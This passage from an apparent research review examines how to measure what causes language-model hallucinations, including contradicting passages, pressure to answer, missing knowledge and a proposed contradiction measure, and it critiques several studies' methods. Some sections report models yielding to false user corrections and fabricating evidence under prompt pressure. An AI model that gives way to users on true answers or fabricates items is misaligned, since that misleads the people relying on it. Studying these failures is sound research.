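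The model then read a passage that supported its belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. For example, a model might believe that boulders thrown out by an asteroid impact carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A plausible contradiction would be that the gravity of Mars formed the grooves, and an implausible one would be that a dance party did. Sun and colleagues also varied whether the model had to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge or rely on the passage alone. In both tasks, the model wrote an explanation and then chose from four options.

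When told to ignore the passage, GPT-5.2 gave its prior answer in 89.2% of cases if the passage supported that answer, 33.7% if the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 71.8% if the contradiction was implausible. When told to use only the passage, it made the opposite mistake of answering from what it had learned, and its accuracy was about 31 points lower with an implausible contradiction than with a supporting passage. The same conflict can therefore produce errors in either direction, and whether an answer counts as an error depends on which source the model was told to follow.

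The fall from 89.2% to 33.7% may not be due to contradiction alone, because the comparison has no neutral condition. A supporting passage may make the model more likely to pick its original answer, so the 55.5-point difference could combine that help with the harm from the contradicting passage. Adding a condition with a passage on the same topic that leaves the question open would separate the two effects. A departure from the model's original answer is also not always a hallucination, since the questions have more than one acceptable answer. To measure a hallucination rate, an experimenter should keep only questions that have one true answer and that the model already answers correctly, then supply passages that deny that answer.

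Comparing models is also risky here, because each model's beliefs determine its question set. The filter left 7,250 questions for GPT-5.2 and only 177 for OLMo2-7B. If GPT-5.2 loses more accuracy than OLMo2-7B, the difference could come from the models or from the questions.

Sun and colleagues did match length in another comparison. They added explanations to the contradicting passages, and as a control they repeated the original passage until it was about as long as the explained version. When the task was to rely on the passage, the explanations raised accuracy, but repetition raised it about as much or more, so the gain need not have come from the reasoning in the explanations.

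In another task, the models read a supporting and a contradicting passage together and had to report both answers. In 23% of the errors, averaged across models, they gave only the contradicting answer. Adding an explanation did not change this share, but repeating the contradicting passage raised it to 48%, which is consistent with the preference for repeated names that Kurfalı and Östling found.

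Contradiction can also affect the grader. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare free-text answers with a reference answer, and GPT-4o sometimes rejected an answer that matched the reference because it disagreed with both. On a sample of 50 answers, its agreement with human graders was 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 between the humans. In a conflict experiment, such a grader makes extra mistakes in the trials that contain the conflict, so subtracting the control doesn't remove them. Sun and colleagues switched to multiple choice for this reason. Grading a sample from each condition by hand is an easier check.

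### Adding flawed context in rounds

All of these experiments switch a contradiction on or off. In *Shadows in the Attention*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried increasing it step by step to see whether the hallucination rate rises too. They tested six open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions from TruthfulQA. Each model answered each question 16 times, first without added context and then with one more snippet of text each time. In the "relevant" series, the snippets were mostly accurate, with some subtle errors. Wei and colleagues describe the "irrelevant" series in two ways, once as misleading content designed to cause hallucinations and once as true facts unrelated to the question.

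The measured hallucination rate rose in both series. With relevant snippets, it rose from about 78% to 90% for Llama3.2-1B and from about 90% to 94% for Llama3-8B. With irrelevant snippets, it approached 100% within a few rounds. If the irrelevant snippets were true but unrelated, this result is evidence against contradiction as the explanation, because text that contradicted nothing raised the rate faster than text containing errors. If they were misleading, the experiment has no series of harmless snippets for comparison.

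The rates start so high partly because of how the answers were graded. Three automatic detectors checked each answer, and an answer counted as a hallucination if any one of them flagged it. One detector looked for names, numbers or technical terms that were absent from the reference answers, so it could flag a correct answer for including an extra true detail. A rate that starts at 90% can also rise by at most 10 percentage points, which makes a real increase harder to detect.

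The published scores suggest a more serious problem, which is that the graded text may have included the added snippets along with the model's answer. For Qwen2.5-1.5B in the relevant series, the word overlap between the graded text and the reference answer was 0.0318 after 7 rounds, 0.0211 after 11 and 0.0158 after 15. This is almost inversely proportional to the number of rounds, as one would expect if the snippets were included. If so, the detectors would have flagged the snippets, and the rate would have risen whatever the model wrote. Increasing the amount of contradiction is a good idea, but these numbers are not reliable estimates of its effect.

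### Measuring a contradiction in bits

Counting snippets is a crude way to measure how strongly sources conflict. In the preprint *A Mathematical Theory of Contradiction* (2025), Cassidy Bridges proposes a measure called $K$, which the accompanying software, Contrakit, can compute. $K$ depends on how well a single account that ignores context can fit every context. The worse the best such account fits, the greater the contradiction.

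Let $p_c(a)$ be the probability of answer $a$ in context $c$, and let $q_c(a)$ be the probability that a context-blind account gives to the same answer. The overlap between them is

$$BC(p_c, q_c) = \sum_a \sqrt{p_c(a)\, q_c(a)}.$$

This is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no answer in common. For each context-blind account, one finds the context where the overlap is smallest, and then chooses the account for which this smallest overlap is as large as possible. Calling that best value $\alpha^*$, Bridges defines

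$$K = -\log_2 \alpha^*.$$

If one account fits every context perfectly, then $\alpha^* = 1$ and $K = 0$ bits.

Bridges derives a minimum error of $1 - 2^{-K}$. The error in a context is the share of probability you would have to move to turn $q_c$ into $p_c$, which equals $1 - \sum_a \min(p_c(a), q_c(a))$. Since $\min(p,q) \le \sqrt{pq}$, the sum in this formula is at most the overlap, $\sum_a \sqrt{p_c(a)\,q_c(a)}$, so the error is at least 1 minus the overlap. Every context-blind account has some context where the overlap is $\alpha^*$ or less, so its error there is at least $1 - \alpha^* = 1 - 2^{-K}$.

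Suppose a company's London office opens at 8 and its Leeds office opens at 9. A model that ignores which office the user means answers "8" with probability $q$ and "9" otherwise. Its overlap with the correct answer is $\sqrt{q}$ for London and $\sqrt{1-q}$ for Leeds. The smaller of these is largest at $q = 0.5$, where both are 0.707. So $K = -\log_2 0.707 = 0.5$ bits, and the floor is $1 - 0.707$, or 29%. But at $q = 0.5$ the model is wrong half the time about each office. Changing $q$ lowers the error for one office and raises it equally for the other, so the worst-case error can't go below 50%.

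The other case needs three contexts. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal each voted yes or no. One document implies that Ann and Ben voted differently, another that Ben and Cal did, and a third that Ann and Cal did. Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three can't, because there are only two ways to vote. Mathematicians call this an odd cycle.

Each document leaves open which of its two people voted yes, so $p_c$ gives a probability of 1/2 to each possibility. The best context-blind account picks at random among the six sets of votes that are not unanimous. A given pair differs in four of the six, so the account gives 1/3 to each of the two permitted possibilities, and the overlap is

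$$2\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{1}{3}} = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}} \approx 0.816.$$

That makes $K$ about 0.29 bits and the floor about 18%. But any fixed set of votes must get at least one of the three pairs wrong, so the actual minimum is 33%.

| | Best overlap | $K$ | Floor | Real minimum for the worst context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposite answers | 0.707 | 0.50 bits | 29% | 50% |
| Three-way odd cycle | 0.816 | 0.29 bits | 18% | 33% |

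The square root makes the floor too low in both cases. A model that is right with probability 0.5 gets an overlap of 0.707, which overstates its accuracy. Squaring the overlap before subtracting it from 1 gives the real minimum in both examples. When the contexts are this simple, though, one can count the unavoidable errors directly, without $K$.

### Why the floor is not a share

The floor on hallucination applies only to a model that ignores the context and has to answer, although Bridges's documentation for Contrakit describes it as holding "regardless of training data or architecture". A model that uses the word "Leeds" to answer "9" makes no error, even though $K$ for the two offices is still 0.5 bits. A model that replies "It depends on the office" doesn't hallucinate either. Bridges also acknowledges in the documentation that keeping track of context avoids the floor. Since language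 models read their prompts, the floor seems more relevant to contradictory training data, where the question may not indicate which source applies.

The floor also measures disagreement with the contexts, which can occur even when an answer is true. If two web pages give different founding years for a company and only one is right, $K$ is again 0.5 bits. A model that always chose the right page would never hallucinate, but the formula would still count its mismatch with the other page as an error.

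There is little evidence so far on how well $K$ predicts what language models do. One author developed both the theory and the software. The Contrakit documentation mentions 11 hallucination experiments on how contradiction limits neural networks, but gives no results from them and no hallucination rate for any language model.

Subtracting a floor from an observed error rate doesn't show how much other causes contribute, even when the floor is correct. Suppose a model gives false answers in 75% of trials on questions like the one about opening hours. A context-blind model would be wrong at least 50% of the time, so pressure or missing knowledge could add at most 25 points, not the 46 left after subtracting the 29% floor. If the model does use context, contradiction may contribute far less than 29 points. The floor also assumes that the model must answer, so even those 29 points wouldn't be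 due to contradiction alone.

Removing the contradiction and asking again measures how much it contributed to the false answers. If the rate of false answers falls from 75% to 70% when both offices open at 8, the contradiction added 5 percentage points. If the rate falls to 10%, it added 65. $K$ for the original questions is 0.5 bits in either case.

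## Telling missing knowledge from knowledge the model fails to use

An experimenter can remove a demand or a contradictory document by deleting it from the prompt. Adding a fact to the prompt makes up for missing knowledge, but it can also correct errors where the model knew the fact and failed to use it. A model given the sentence "The company opened in 1987" will usually answer 1987, whether it never learned the year or learned it and would otherwise have given a different one. Suppose a model gets 100 questions wrong because it lacks 30 of the answers and fails to use the other 70. Supplying the facts could correct all 100, which would make missing knowledge seem to explain every error. The experimenter has to identify the 30 answers the model lacks before attributing errors to any other cause.

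No test can perfectly distinguish missing knowledge from knowledge the model fails to use, because knowledge counts as missing only if every way of asking for it fails, and nobody can try them all. Researchers use various imperfect tests instead, which give very different estimates of how much knowledge is missing.

### Asking again

Kim and colleagues' re-asking test stays close to this definition. They asked two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, questions from SimpleQA and from the large trivia collection TriviaQA. They then asked again, without adding hints, using up to 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five sampling settings. They gave one of three labels to each question that a model failed to answer correctly the first time.

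| Label | Rule | Share with answer-only instructions | Share with an "I don't know" instruction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | At least one version gets a correct answer | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulation | Every version gets a confident wrong answer | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | No version gets a correct answer, and at least one gets an uncertain reply | 2% | 32% |

The shares are based on ten paraphrases per question, about the number at which the labels stabilize. The added instruction tells the model to say "I don't know" if it is uncertain.

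A single uncertain reply is enough to change a question's label, so we can't conclude from the labels that this one instruction eliminated nearly nine tenths of the confabulations. Ten paraphrases, three instructions and five sampling settings make 150 versions of a question, and if the model answers all of them confidently and wrongly, the question counts as a confabulation. The fourth instruction adds 50 more. If the model says "I don't know" to one of those and answers the other 49 wrongly, the question moves to "expressed uncertainty", although the hallucination rate over all 200 versions is still 99.5%. The error rate may have fallen much further than that, but we can't tell from the labels alone.

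Confabulation is also different from missing knowledge. Knowledge counts as missing if no version of a question draws out the correct answer, whether or not the model admits that it doesn't know. The last two labels together cover 38% of the questions without the extra instruction and 36% with it. Reducing the pressure to answer through this instruction therefore changed how often the models admitted ignorance but barely changed how much they appeared to know.

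Kim and colleagues point out that asking in more ways can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse. They therefore treat the share of confabulations as an upper bound on the knowledge that prompting can't reach. That would be right if every correct answer came from knowledge, but some may be lucky guesses. Suppose a model has no idea which of 20 counties a town is in and picks one at random. Over 30 independent guesses, its chance of being right at least once is

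$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 79\%.$$

Paraphrases don't produce independent guesses, so the real risk of a correct answer by luck is smaller. Still, the typical semantic illusion qualified only narrowly, with a median of 17% of paraphrases answered correctly for Gemma and 13% for Llama. Kim and colleagues checked that the paraphrases did not make the correct answer more probable. This rules out hints in the wording, but the model could still have guessed correctly by luck. Counting the wrong answers too would be a simple further check. If the right county comes up twice in 30 attempts and so do several wrong ones, the model is probably guessing.

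The shares also may not be typical of what users see, because Kim and colleagues assembled the questions to cover all the categories.

An earlier test was much stricter. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters each question six times. They treated a model as knowing the answer if all six responses were correct and as ignorant if none were, and they excluded everything in between. This removes most lucky guesses, but it also removes questions that a model sometimes gets right, which contribute to any real hallucination rate.

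Simhi and colleagues then changed the prompt on the questions each model knew. When asked for entirely factual and precise answers, the models got 4–12% of these questions wrong, depending on the model and question set. Llama, for instance, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but now answered "Arctic fox". When the prompt instead began with three other questions, each with a false answer, the models got 11–24% wrong.

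The lower figures are hard to interpret. The request for factual answers came with one worked example, while the original prompt had three, so the wording wasn't the only change. Six correct answers also don't prove that a model is always right, since one that answers a question correctly 90% of the time would get all six right 53% of the time, and might then fail under any new prompt. Repeating the original prompt a seventh and eighth time would show how many of the errors came from this inconsistency.

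### Reading the probabilities

With an open model, an experimenter can look directly at the probability of the correct answer. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, did this at the first token of the answer. Let $S$ be the set of tokens that could begin any accepted form of the correct answer. The probability on the correct answer is then

$$P_{\text{mass}} = \sum_{v \in S} P(v \mid \text{question}).$$

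In one example, the correct answer is St Basil's Cathedral. The model gave a total probability of about 50% to first tokens that could begin a correct answer, including "Saint" (24%), "C" (13%) and "St" (12%). But the most probable single token was "Mos", at 31%, which begins a wrong answer. A model that always chooses the most probable token will therefore get this question wrong.

Yeom and colleagues call an error a commitment failure if $P_{\text{mass}}$ was at least 0.2. They tested nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models on 3,000 short questions each, always choosing the most probable token. They count any reply without an accepted answer as a hallucination, so an abstention would count too. The table shows results for the smallest and largest model in each family at different cutoffs.

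| | Errors | $P_{\text{mass}}$ at least 0.1 | At least 0.2 | At least 0.4 | At least 0.2, and the first token fits no accepted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2,751 | 28.2% | 16.5% | 6.5% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,908 | 44.3% | 40.7% | 35.6% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,559 | 26.8% | 15.7% | 6.9% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,659 | 53.6% | 47.0% | 37.4% | 10.2% |

Commitment failures made up 16–47% of errors. In about 80% of these, however, the model's answer began with a token that fits the correct answer and then diverged from it. If the correct answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine", it must have given "Adam" a high probability, but it may have done so because of Levine rather than Smith. The last column excludes these cases, which leaves 2.9–10.2% of errors. This is the better estimate of how often a model gave the correct answer substantial probability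 and then chose another, though it may still be slightly too high because a token like "Saint" begins many names.

Grading could also inflate the headline figure. Of the errors that began correctly, around 80% in the largest models matched an accepted answer for at least the first two tokens. Yeom and colleagues give the example of a model answering "George Washington Carver" instead of "George Washington". But their grader searches the reply for an accepted answer, so it would normally mark that reply correct. Some of the replies graded as errors may be correct answers in a form missing from the list of accepted answers.

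Yeom and colleagues also examined why the models missed the right answer. They compared the strict failures with correct answers that passed the same 0.2 cutoff, and found that no single spelling had a high probability in the failures. They describe the two groups as matched, but an appendix gives an average $P_{\text{mass}}$ of about 0.26 for the failures and 0.79 for the correct answers in Qwen3.5-9B. The models mostly just gave the right answer a lower probability in the failures. Adding up the probabilities of different spellings before choosing an answer corrected only about 2% of the strict failures in the two largest instruction-trained models.

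When hallucination rates are measured over repeated trials, the number of commitment failures depends partly on the sampling setting. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 30%, always taking the top token can make it wrong every time, while sampling in proportion to the probabilities would make it wrong about 70% of the time. That difference isn't caused by missing knowledge, pressure or contradiction, so it belongs in the remainder.

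### Supplying part of the answer

A person who can't recall a name may get it from the first letter. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tried the equivalent on 16 open models. They started the model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. They left out one-token answers, where the hint would be the whole answer. On three sets of English questions, this corrected 40–50% of the errors in 13 models and a smaller share in the three weakest. In Llama-3.1 8B, the first token alone corrected more errors than all longer hints combined.

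Giving a model the first token of an answer can also help it guess. Someone who knows nothing about the 1900 Olympics may guess Paris on hearing that the host city starts with "P". To separate knowledge from guessing, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer and tested each question once with the first token of its own answer and once with the first token of its partner's. They used only pairs where the model had given the two tokens about the same probability, and only questions where the correct first token was not among the model's top candidates. If the hint only narrowed the options, the model should continue from the wrong token as confidently as from the right one.

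Four models continued the right beginning more confidently than the wrong one in 60–67% of cases, where chance is 50%. This is clear evidence of some hidden knowledge. If a model always favors the right beginning when it has the answer, and is equally likely to favor either when it doesn't, these rates mean that it has the answer to between 20% and 33% of these questions. The hint, rather than stored knowledge, may therefore explain a good part of the corrections.

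*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each model was given the passage leading up to a fact, typically about 100 words, cut off just before the answer. A model counts as having encoded the fact if it correctly completes the passage, or correctly answers a question placed after it, in more than half of eight attempts. The "empty shelves" in the title are facts the model hasn't encoded, and the "lost keys" are cases where it has encoded the fact but fails on ordinary questions about it.

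By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts. But they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts when they answered without reasoning first, and 11–12% when they reasoned. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall failures account for more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors.

Two features of the test raise that share. First, the passage gives the model extra information. A model that can produce a name only after reading 100 words of the original article fails every ordinary way of asking for it, so the knowledge is missing by the stricter definition even though the model encoded it. Second, the test counts a fact as known only if the model passes four questions, two in the order of the source ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two in reverse ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?"). A model that passes three of the four is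 counted as failing to recall the fact, though it may answer correctly in most trials.

Asking a model to reason before it answers is a fairer aid, because it adds no facts. Calderon and colleagues found that in models built for reasoning, this recovered 40–65% of the facts the models had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. Sok and colleagues had Llama-3.1 reason through each question 16 times. At least one attempt was correct for 59% of the 8B model's original errors and 47% of the 70B model's. If none of those successes were luck, the 8B model lacked the knowledge for at most 41% of its errors and the 70B model for at most 53%.

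*Knowing Without Naming* (2026) sorted cases where models failed to produce a word by whether they could still recognize it. Neither the models' own reports nor signals computed from them reliably predicted whether a model would recognize the word, so asking a model whether it knows may not be a good substitute for testing it, even though asking takes far less work.

Calderon and colleagues also compared wording close to the source with more natural wording in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference. This needn't conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that paraphrases corrected many errors, because rewording can help on some questions and hurt on others without changing the average, as Ganesh and colleagues found on medical questions. But it does suggest that some successes under a paraphrase come from asking again rather than from the new wording. An experimenter can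 test this by repeating the original wording as many times as there are paraphrases.

### How often the training text contains the fact

All of these tests leave the model's knowledge unchanged. An experimenter could vary that knowledge by inventing a few thousand people, writing short biographies of them, and training copies of a small model on text in which a given birthday appears never, once, ten times or a hundred times. Everything else about the training text, including its total length, should stay the same. Comparing hallucination rates across these frequencies would show how much missing knowledge contributes to hallucination. It would also test the prediction by Kalai and colleagues that facts appearing only once set a lower limit on errors.

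Nobody outside the developers can do this with a leading commercial model, so Calderon and colleagues used page views as a substitute. They compared facts from the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth.

| Gemini-3-Pro | Most-visited pages | Least-visited pages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded the fact | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5 points |
| Recalled it directly, if encoded | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 points |

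The gap between obscure and popular topics here is much larger in recall than in whether the model learned the facts. At least for the best models, this is good evidence against treating obscurity as a measure of missing knowledge, although errors about obscure topics are usually explained that way. It is weaker evidence about the effect of training frequency, because page views measure how many people read a page rather than how many training documents cover its topic, and popular pages may also contain different kinds of facts.

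The balance also shifts with model size. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model had not encoded and could not answer fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures made up a growing share of the errors. Experimenters therefore can't assume that the share of missing knowledge they measure in a small open model holds for a large one.

### Sorting the questions instead of the errors

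One can also decide in advance what each question tests. In *PRISM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 9,448 questions and tasks in four groups, which they treat as independent. Depending on the group, an error counts as missing knowledge, a knowledge error (the model learned something false or outdated), a reasoning error or a failure to follow instructions. Of the 24 models they tested, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average failure rate. It failed on 6% of the missing-knowledge questions, 14% of the knowledge-error questions, 16% of the instruction tasks and 20% of the reasoning tasks.

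Each of these four numbers comes from a different set of questions, so they are not shares of a single hallucination rate. Their average weights the sets equally, regardless of how often users would ask each kind of question. "Hallucination" here also includes breaking a rule against commas, even though doing so doesn't make a statement false.

More importantly, a question keeps the same label regardless of why a particular model got it wrong. About 59% of the missing-knowledge questions concern private, invented or very recent facts, which most of the models can't have learned. The rest come from specialist collections, including published science and medical questions that a model may well have learned, so an error on one of those could be a failure of recall. Wu and colleagues say their missing-knowledge cases include some where the knowledge exists but the model doesn't retrieve it.

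Their experiment with further training shows that the error rate on such questions can change for other reasons. After training on worked solutions to school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B's error rate on the missing-knowledge questions rose from 12% to 30%. The training may have made the model forget some science. But it can't have removed private or invented facts the model never had, so any extra errors on questions about those facts must have another cause, such as a greater readiness to answer.

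### From a label to a cause

The tests disagree partly because they require different things of a model before crediting it with an answer.

| Test | Help given | The model has the answer if |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | New wordings, instructions and sampling settings | One reply is correct |
| Simhi and colleagues | Worked examples of other questions | All six replies are correct |
| Yeom and colleagues | None | Its possible first tokens have at least 20% of the probability |
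| Sok and colleagues | The first token of the answer | It completes the answer, with further tests for guessing |
| Calderon and colleagues | About 100 words of the source | More than half of the replies to one task are correct |

If a model answers a question correctly once in 30 attempts, the first rule counts the question as known. Simhi and colleagues would place it in neither of their groups if that one success were among their six attempts. The share of errors "due to missing knowledge" therefore depends on the test, so anyone reporting it should name the test too.

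Even a correct label does not measure how much a cause contributed. In the example of the 40 missing facts, every error would be labeled "missing knowledge", yet removing the demand for an answer would eliminate them all. A semantic illusion narrows down the cause even less, because it shows only that the model could produce the answer. The original error could still come from pressure, a contradiction, an unlucky wording or the sampling setting.

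Confabulations also mix missing facts with learned falsehoods, and asking the same question repeatedly can help to tell these apart. Three different birthdays in three trials suggest guessing, whereas the same wrong date 30 times suggests something the model learned, or at least a strong default guess. Kim and colleagues found that correction methods that supply external knowledge corrected only about 20% of the confabulations they flagged, a smaller share than of the semantic illusions. They attribute this to the methods often failing to supply the missing fact, but learned falsehoods may be another reason.

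*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested whether models could choose between two candidates, and asked separately about the fact that rules out the wrong one and the fact that fits the right one. In one Claude setting, the model answered both separate questions correctly for 76.34% of the items, but still chose the wrong candidate on 18.99% of those. These wrong choices made up 60.66% of its errors, and complete ignorance explained at most 5.50%.

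Missing facts probably don't explain all of the other 39% of errors, which occurred on items where the model had at least one fact wrong. These figures imply an error rate of about 40% on those items and 23.9% overall. If supplying the facts lowered the error rate on those items to the 19% seen on the rest, the overall rate would also fall to 19%, which would remove only about a fifth of all errors. The 39% is nearly twice that share because it includes errors the model would have made even with the right facts.

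To measure how much a suspected cause contributes, an experimenter should first label each question by whether the model has the knowledge to answer it, then run fresh trials with and without a change to that cause and compare the error rates within each group. If a question was labeled "missing" because the model failed it ten times, counting those same ten failures makes the group's error rate 100% by construction. Simhi and colleagues came close to this design when they added an instruction to be factual regardless of any problems in the text. The instruction corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on questions for which the models had the knowledge, and at most about 3% of the errors on questions for which they lacked it.

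## Running the causes together and apart, and computing their contributions

Changing one cause at a time can miss what two causes do together. A model might ignore a false document when it is allowed to answer "unknown" but copy the same document when a form requires an answer. To detect this, an experimenter has to test every combination of the causes, which statisticians call a crossed design. If there are two causes and each can be on or off, every question needs four versions.

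In this invented example, an experimenter has 200 questions about the year a company opened, and each prompt includes a short passage about the company. When the contradiction is on, the passage gives a wrong year. When it is off, a sentence of the same length about something else replaces the sentence with the wrong year. When the pressure is on, the prompt requires a year in every record. When it is off, the prompt also accepts "unknown".

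| Version (invented figures) | Correct | Hallucinated | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 75% | 5% | 20% |
| Pressure alone | 68% | 30% | 2% |
| Contradiction alone | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Both | 37% | 60% | 3% |

### Setting up the comparison

The experimenter first asks each question plainly, with no passage and no form, and keeps the ones the model answers correctly, so that missing knowledge can explain few of the errors. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, studied what models do after a user "corrects" a true answer, and required correct answers to two wordings of each question. Between 1.5% and 21% of their 1,500 questions passed, depending on the model, so a strict screen can leave a small and unusual set. A loose screen lets through lucky guesses, which raise the hallucination rate in the version with neither cause. To study missing knowledge too, the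 experimenter can run the same four versions on the questions that failed the screen and analyse them separately.

The answers used for screening can't also count as trials, because the screen determines their results, as in the tests for missing knowledge. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, screened the other way and kept questions that a model got wrong without any documents. They crossed four levels of evidence with four versions of the conversation, three that included the model's wrong answer in different ways and one that left it out, and ran 26,665 trials on four open models. But they didn't rerun the questions with neither evidence nor the wrong answer, so their results don't measure how much the wrong answer adds when the model has no evidence.

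Next, the experimenter writes the four versions, which should differ only in the two causes. The choice of control can reverse the apparent direction of an effect. In *BeliefScope*, Guo and Cui (2026) added a message from someone, such as a manager, who wanted a particular conclusion, and compared it with two messages that favored no conclusion. They scored the effect from −1 to 1, where a positive score means that the model moved toward the conclusion that person wanted. When Qwen3-8B had to oppose a proposition, support it or say it was uncertain, the score was 0.08 against a control that gave no direction and −0.13 against a control that encouraged attention to the evidence. Using two controls is worthwhile because a large gap between their results shows that at least one of them has an effect of its own.

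The position of the text also matters. In Dutta and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3.5 4B accepted a false answer 27.3 percentage points more often when the pressure was spread over several turns than when it all came at the end. Results also varied substantially with the wording across twelve independently written pressure prompts.

Even the number of answer options can affect the results. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) replaced the option "Unknown" with irrelevant words such as "Cerulean", and the rate at which models chose that option changed by at most 6.2 percentage points. Apparently, an extra option draws some answers regardless of its wording. If only the version without pressure has an extra option, that option may cause part of the difference between the versions. Adding an irrelevant option to the version with pressure would show whether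 it does.

Pagadala and colleagues kept their uninformative passages within 10% of the length of the informative ones, and used the same passages in the same order whatever the conversation contained. But one of their switches changed both the speaker and the wording. In two versions the assistant had stated the wrong answer, and in another a user claimed to be certain of it and asked for confirmation. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects.

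The experimenter shuffles the trials from all versions together and runs each in a new conversation. If the versions run one after another, a change in the service halfway through will look like an effect of pressure or contradiction. Comparing early and late trials of the same version can reveal such a change.

Old messages can cause more errors. Dutta and colleagues took 46 conversations in which Llama 3.2 3B had accepted a false correction, and asked the original question again. The model answered correctly in 16 cases with the whole conversation still in the prompt, and in 42 with only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement before the repeated question. The Qwen and DeepSeek models in the same test showed no reliable difference, so the effect depends on the model. An experimenter can look for it by checking whether a version's error rate depends on which version ran before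 it.

The grader should see the question, the true year and the reply, but not the version. The reply's style can still influence the grade. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) asked a model to interpret statistical results under four framings, one of which demanded brutal criticism. A second model graded each reply on whether its conclusion was wrong and whether only its tone was off. For brutal criticism of a genuine effect, the grader marked 97% of replies as wrong in substance and 100% as off in tone only. At least 29 of the 30 replies therefore received both labels, which are incompatible because the second requires an essentially correct conclusion. This suggests that the grader was reacting to the harsh language. In the founding-year example, the experimenter could avoid most of this influence by giving the grader only the year from the reply, or "unknown".

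Finally, the experimenter reports abstentions as well as errors, because either can lower accuracy. When a user insisted on a wrong answer in Pagadala and colleagues' experiment, the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b fell from 94.9% to 82.4%, even though the passages in the prompt contained the right answer. The model repeated the user's answer in only 4.7% of replies, while its abstentions rose from 0.4% to 8.3%.

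### Computing the contributions

Write $R_0$ for the hallucination rate with neither cause, $R_P$ with pressure alone, $R_C$ with contradiction alone and $R_{PC}$ with both. In the invented example, the two causes together raise the rate from 5% to 60%, an excess of 55 percentage points. Pressure alone adds 25 points and contradiction alone adds 15, which makes 40. The other 15 points are the interaction:

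$$I = R_{PC} - R_P - R_C + R_0 = 60 - 30 - 20 + 5 = 15.$$

The interaction seems to arise because pressure to answer suppresses abstentions that the contradiction would otherwise cause. When the prompt accepts "unknown", the contradiction raises abstentions from 20% to 40%. Requiring a year almost eliminates those abstentions, so pressure adds 40 points of hallucination when there is a contradiction and only 25 when there isn't.

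Real interactions can be much larger. *Depth and Autonomy* (2025) varied two forms of pressure together in a task where a model listed pieces of evidence that it had to make up. The prompt asked for either 0–10 or 1–10 items, and either offered a way to abstain or didn't. Without that offer, raising the minimum from 0 to 1 increased the average number of fabricated items by 2.1, from 5.26 to 7.36. With the offer, the average rose only from 0 to 0.16.

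Balani and Panda found a similar pattern when they crossed their framings with four kinds of data. Demanding brutal criticism raised the rate of wrong conclusions from 0% to 97% when the effect was genuine, but left it at 0% when a confounding variable explained the result. These figures leave little doubt that framing and data type interact. However, the chi-square test that Balani and Panda offer as evidence is the wrong one, because it tests whether any of the 16 combinations differ and could be significant even if the two effects simply added up.

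One way to turn the four rates into contributions is to start from the version with both causes and remove one at a time. Removing pressure lowers the rate from 60% to 20%, which prevents 67% of the errors. Removing the contradiction instead lowers it to 30%, which prevents 50%. The shares add up to 117%, again because some errors need both causes.

The Shapley rule, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a group's winnings among its members, gives contributions that do add up. It introduces the causes one at a time, records how much each adds, and averages over every possible order. If pressure comes first, it adds 25 points and contradiction then adds 30. If contradiction comes first, it adds 15 and pressure then adds 40. The averages are

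$$\phi_P = \frac{25 + 40}{2} = 32.5, \qquad \phi_C = \frac{30 + 15}{2} = 22.5,$$

which add up to the excess of 55. With two causes, this is the same as giving each one its separate effect plus half of the interaction.

Epidemiologists use the same averaging. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) describes Eide and Gefeller's 1995 proposal to remove risk factors one at a time and record how much each removal lowers the disease rate. Averaging each factor's reductions over all possible orders gives it a single share. *Approaches to quantify the contribution of multiple anemia risk factors* notes that $m$ factors have $m!$ orders. Adding a third cause with two settings would therefore require an average over six orders, as well as eight versions of each question.

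| Rule | Pressure | Contradiction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the version with neither | 25 points | 15 points | 40 points |
| Removed from the version with both | 40 points (67% of errors) | 30 points (50%) | 70 points (117%) |
| Shapley average | 32.5 points (54%) | 22.5 points (38%) | 55 points (92%) |

The remaining 5 points, or 8% of the errors, occur without either cause and belong in the remainder.

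A team deciding what to fix first should look at both the removal figures and the correct answers. In the example, removing pressure prevents more hallucinations than removing the contradiction, but it raises correct answers only from 37% to 40%, because most of the prevented hallucinations become abstentions. Removing the contradiction raises correct answers to 68%.

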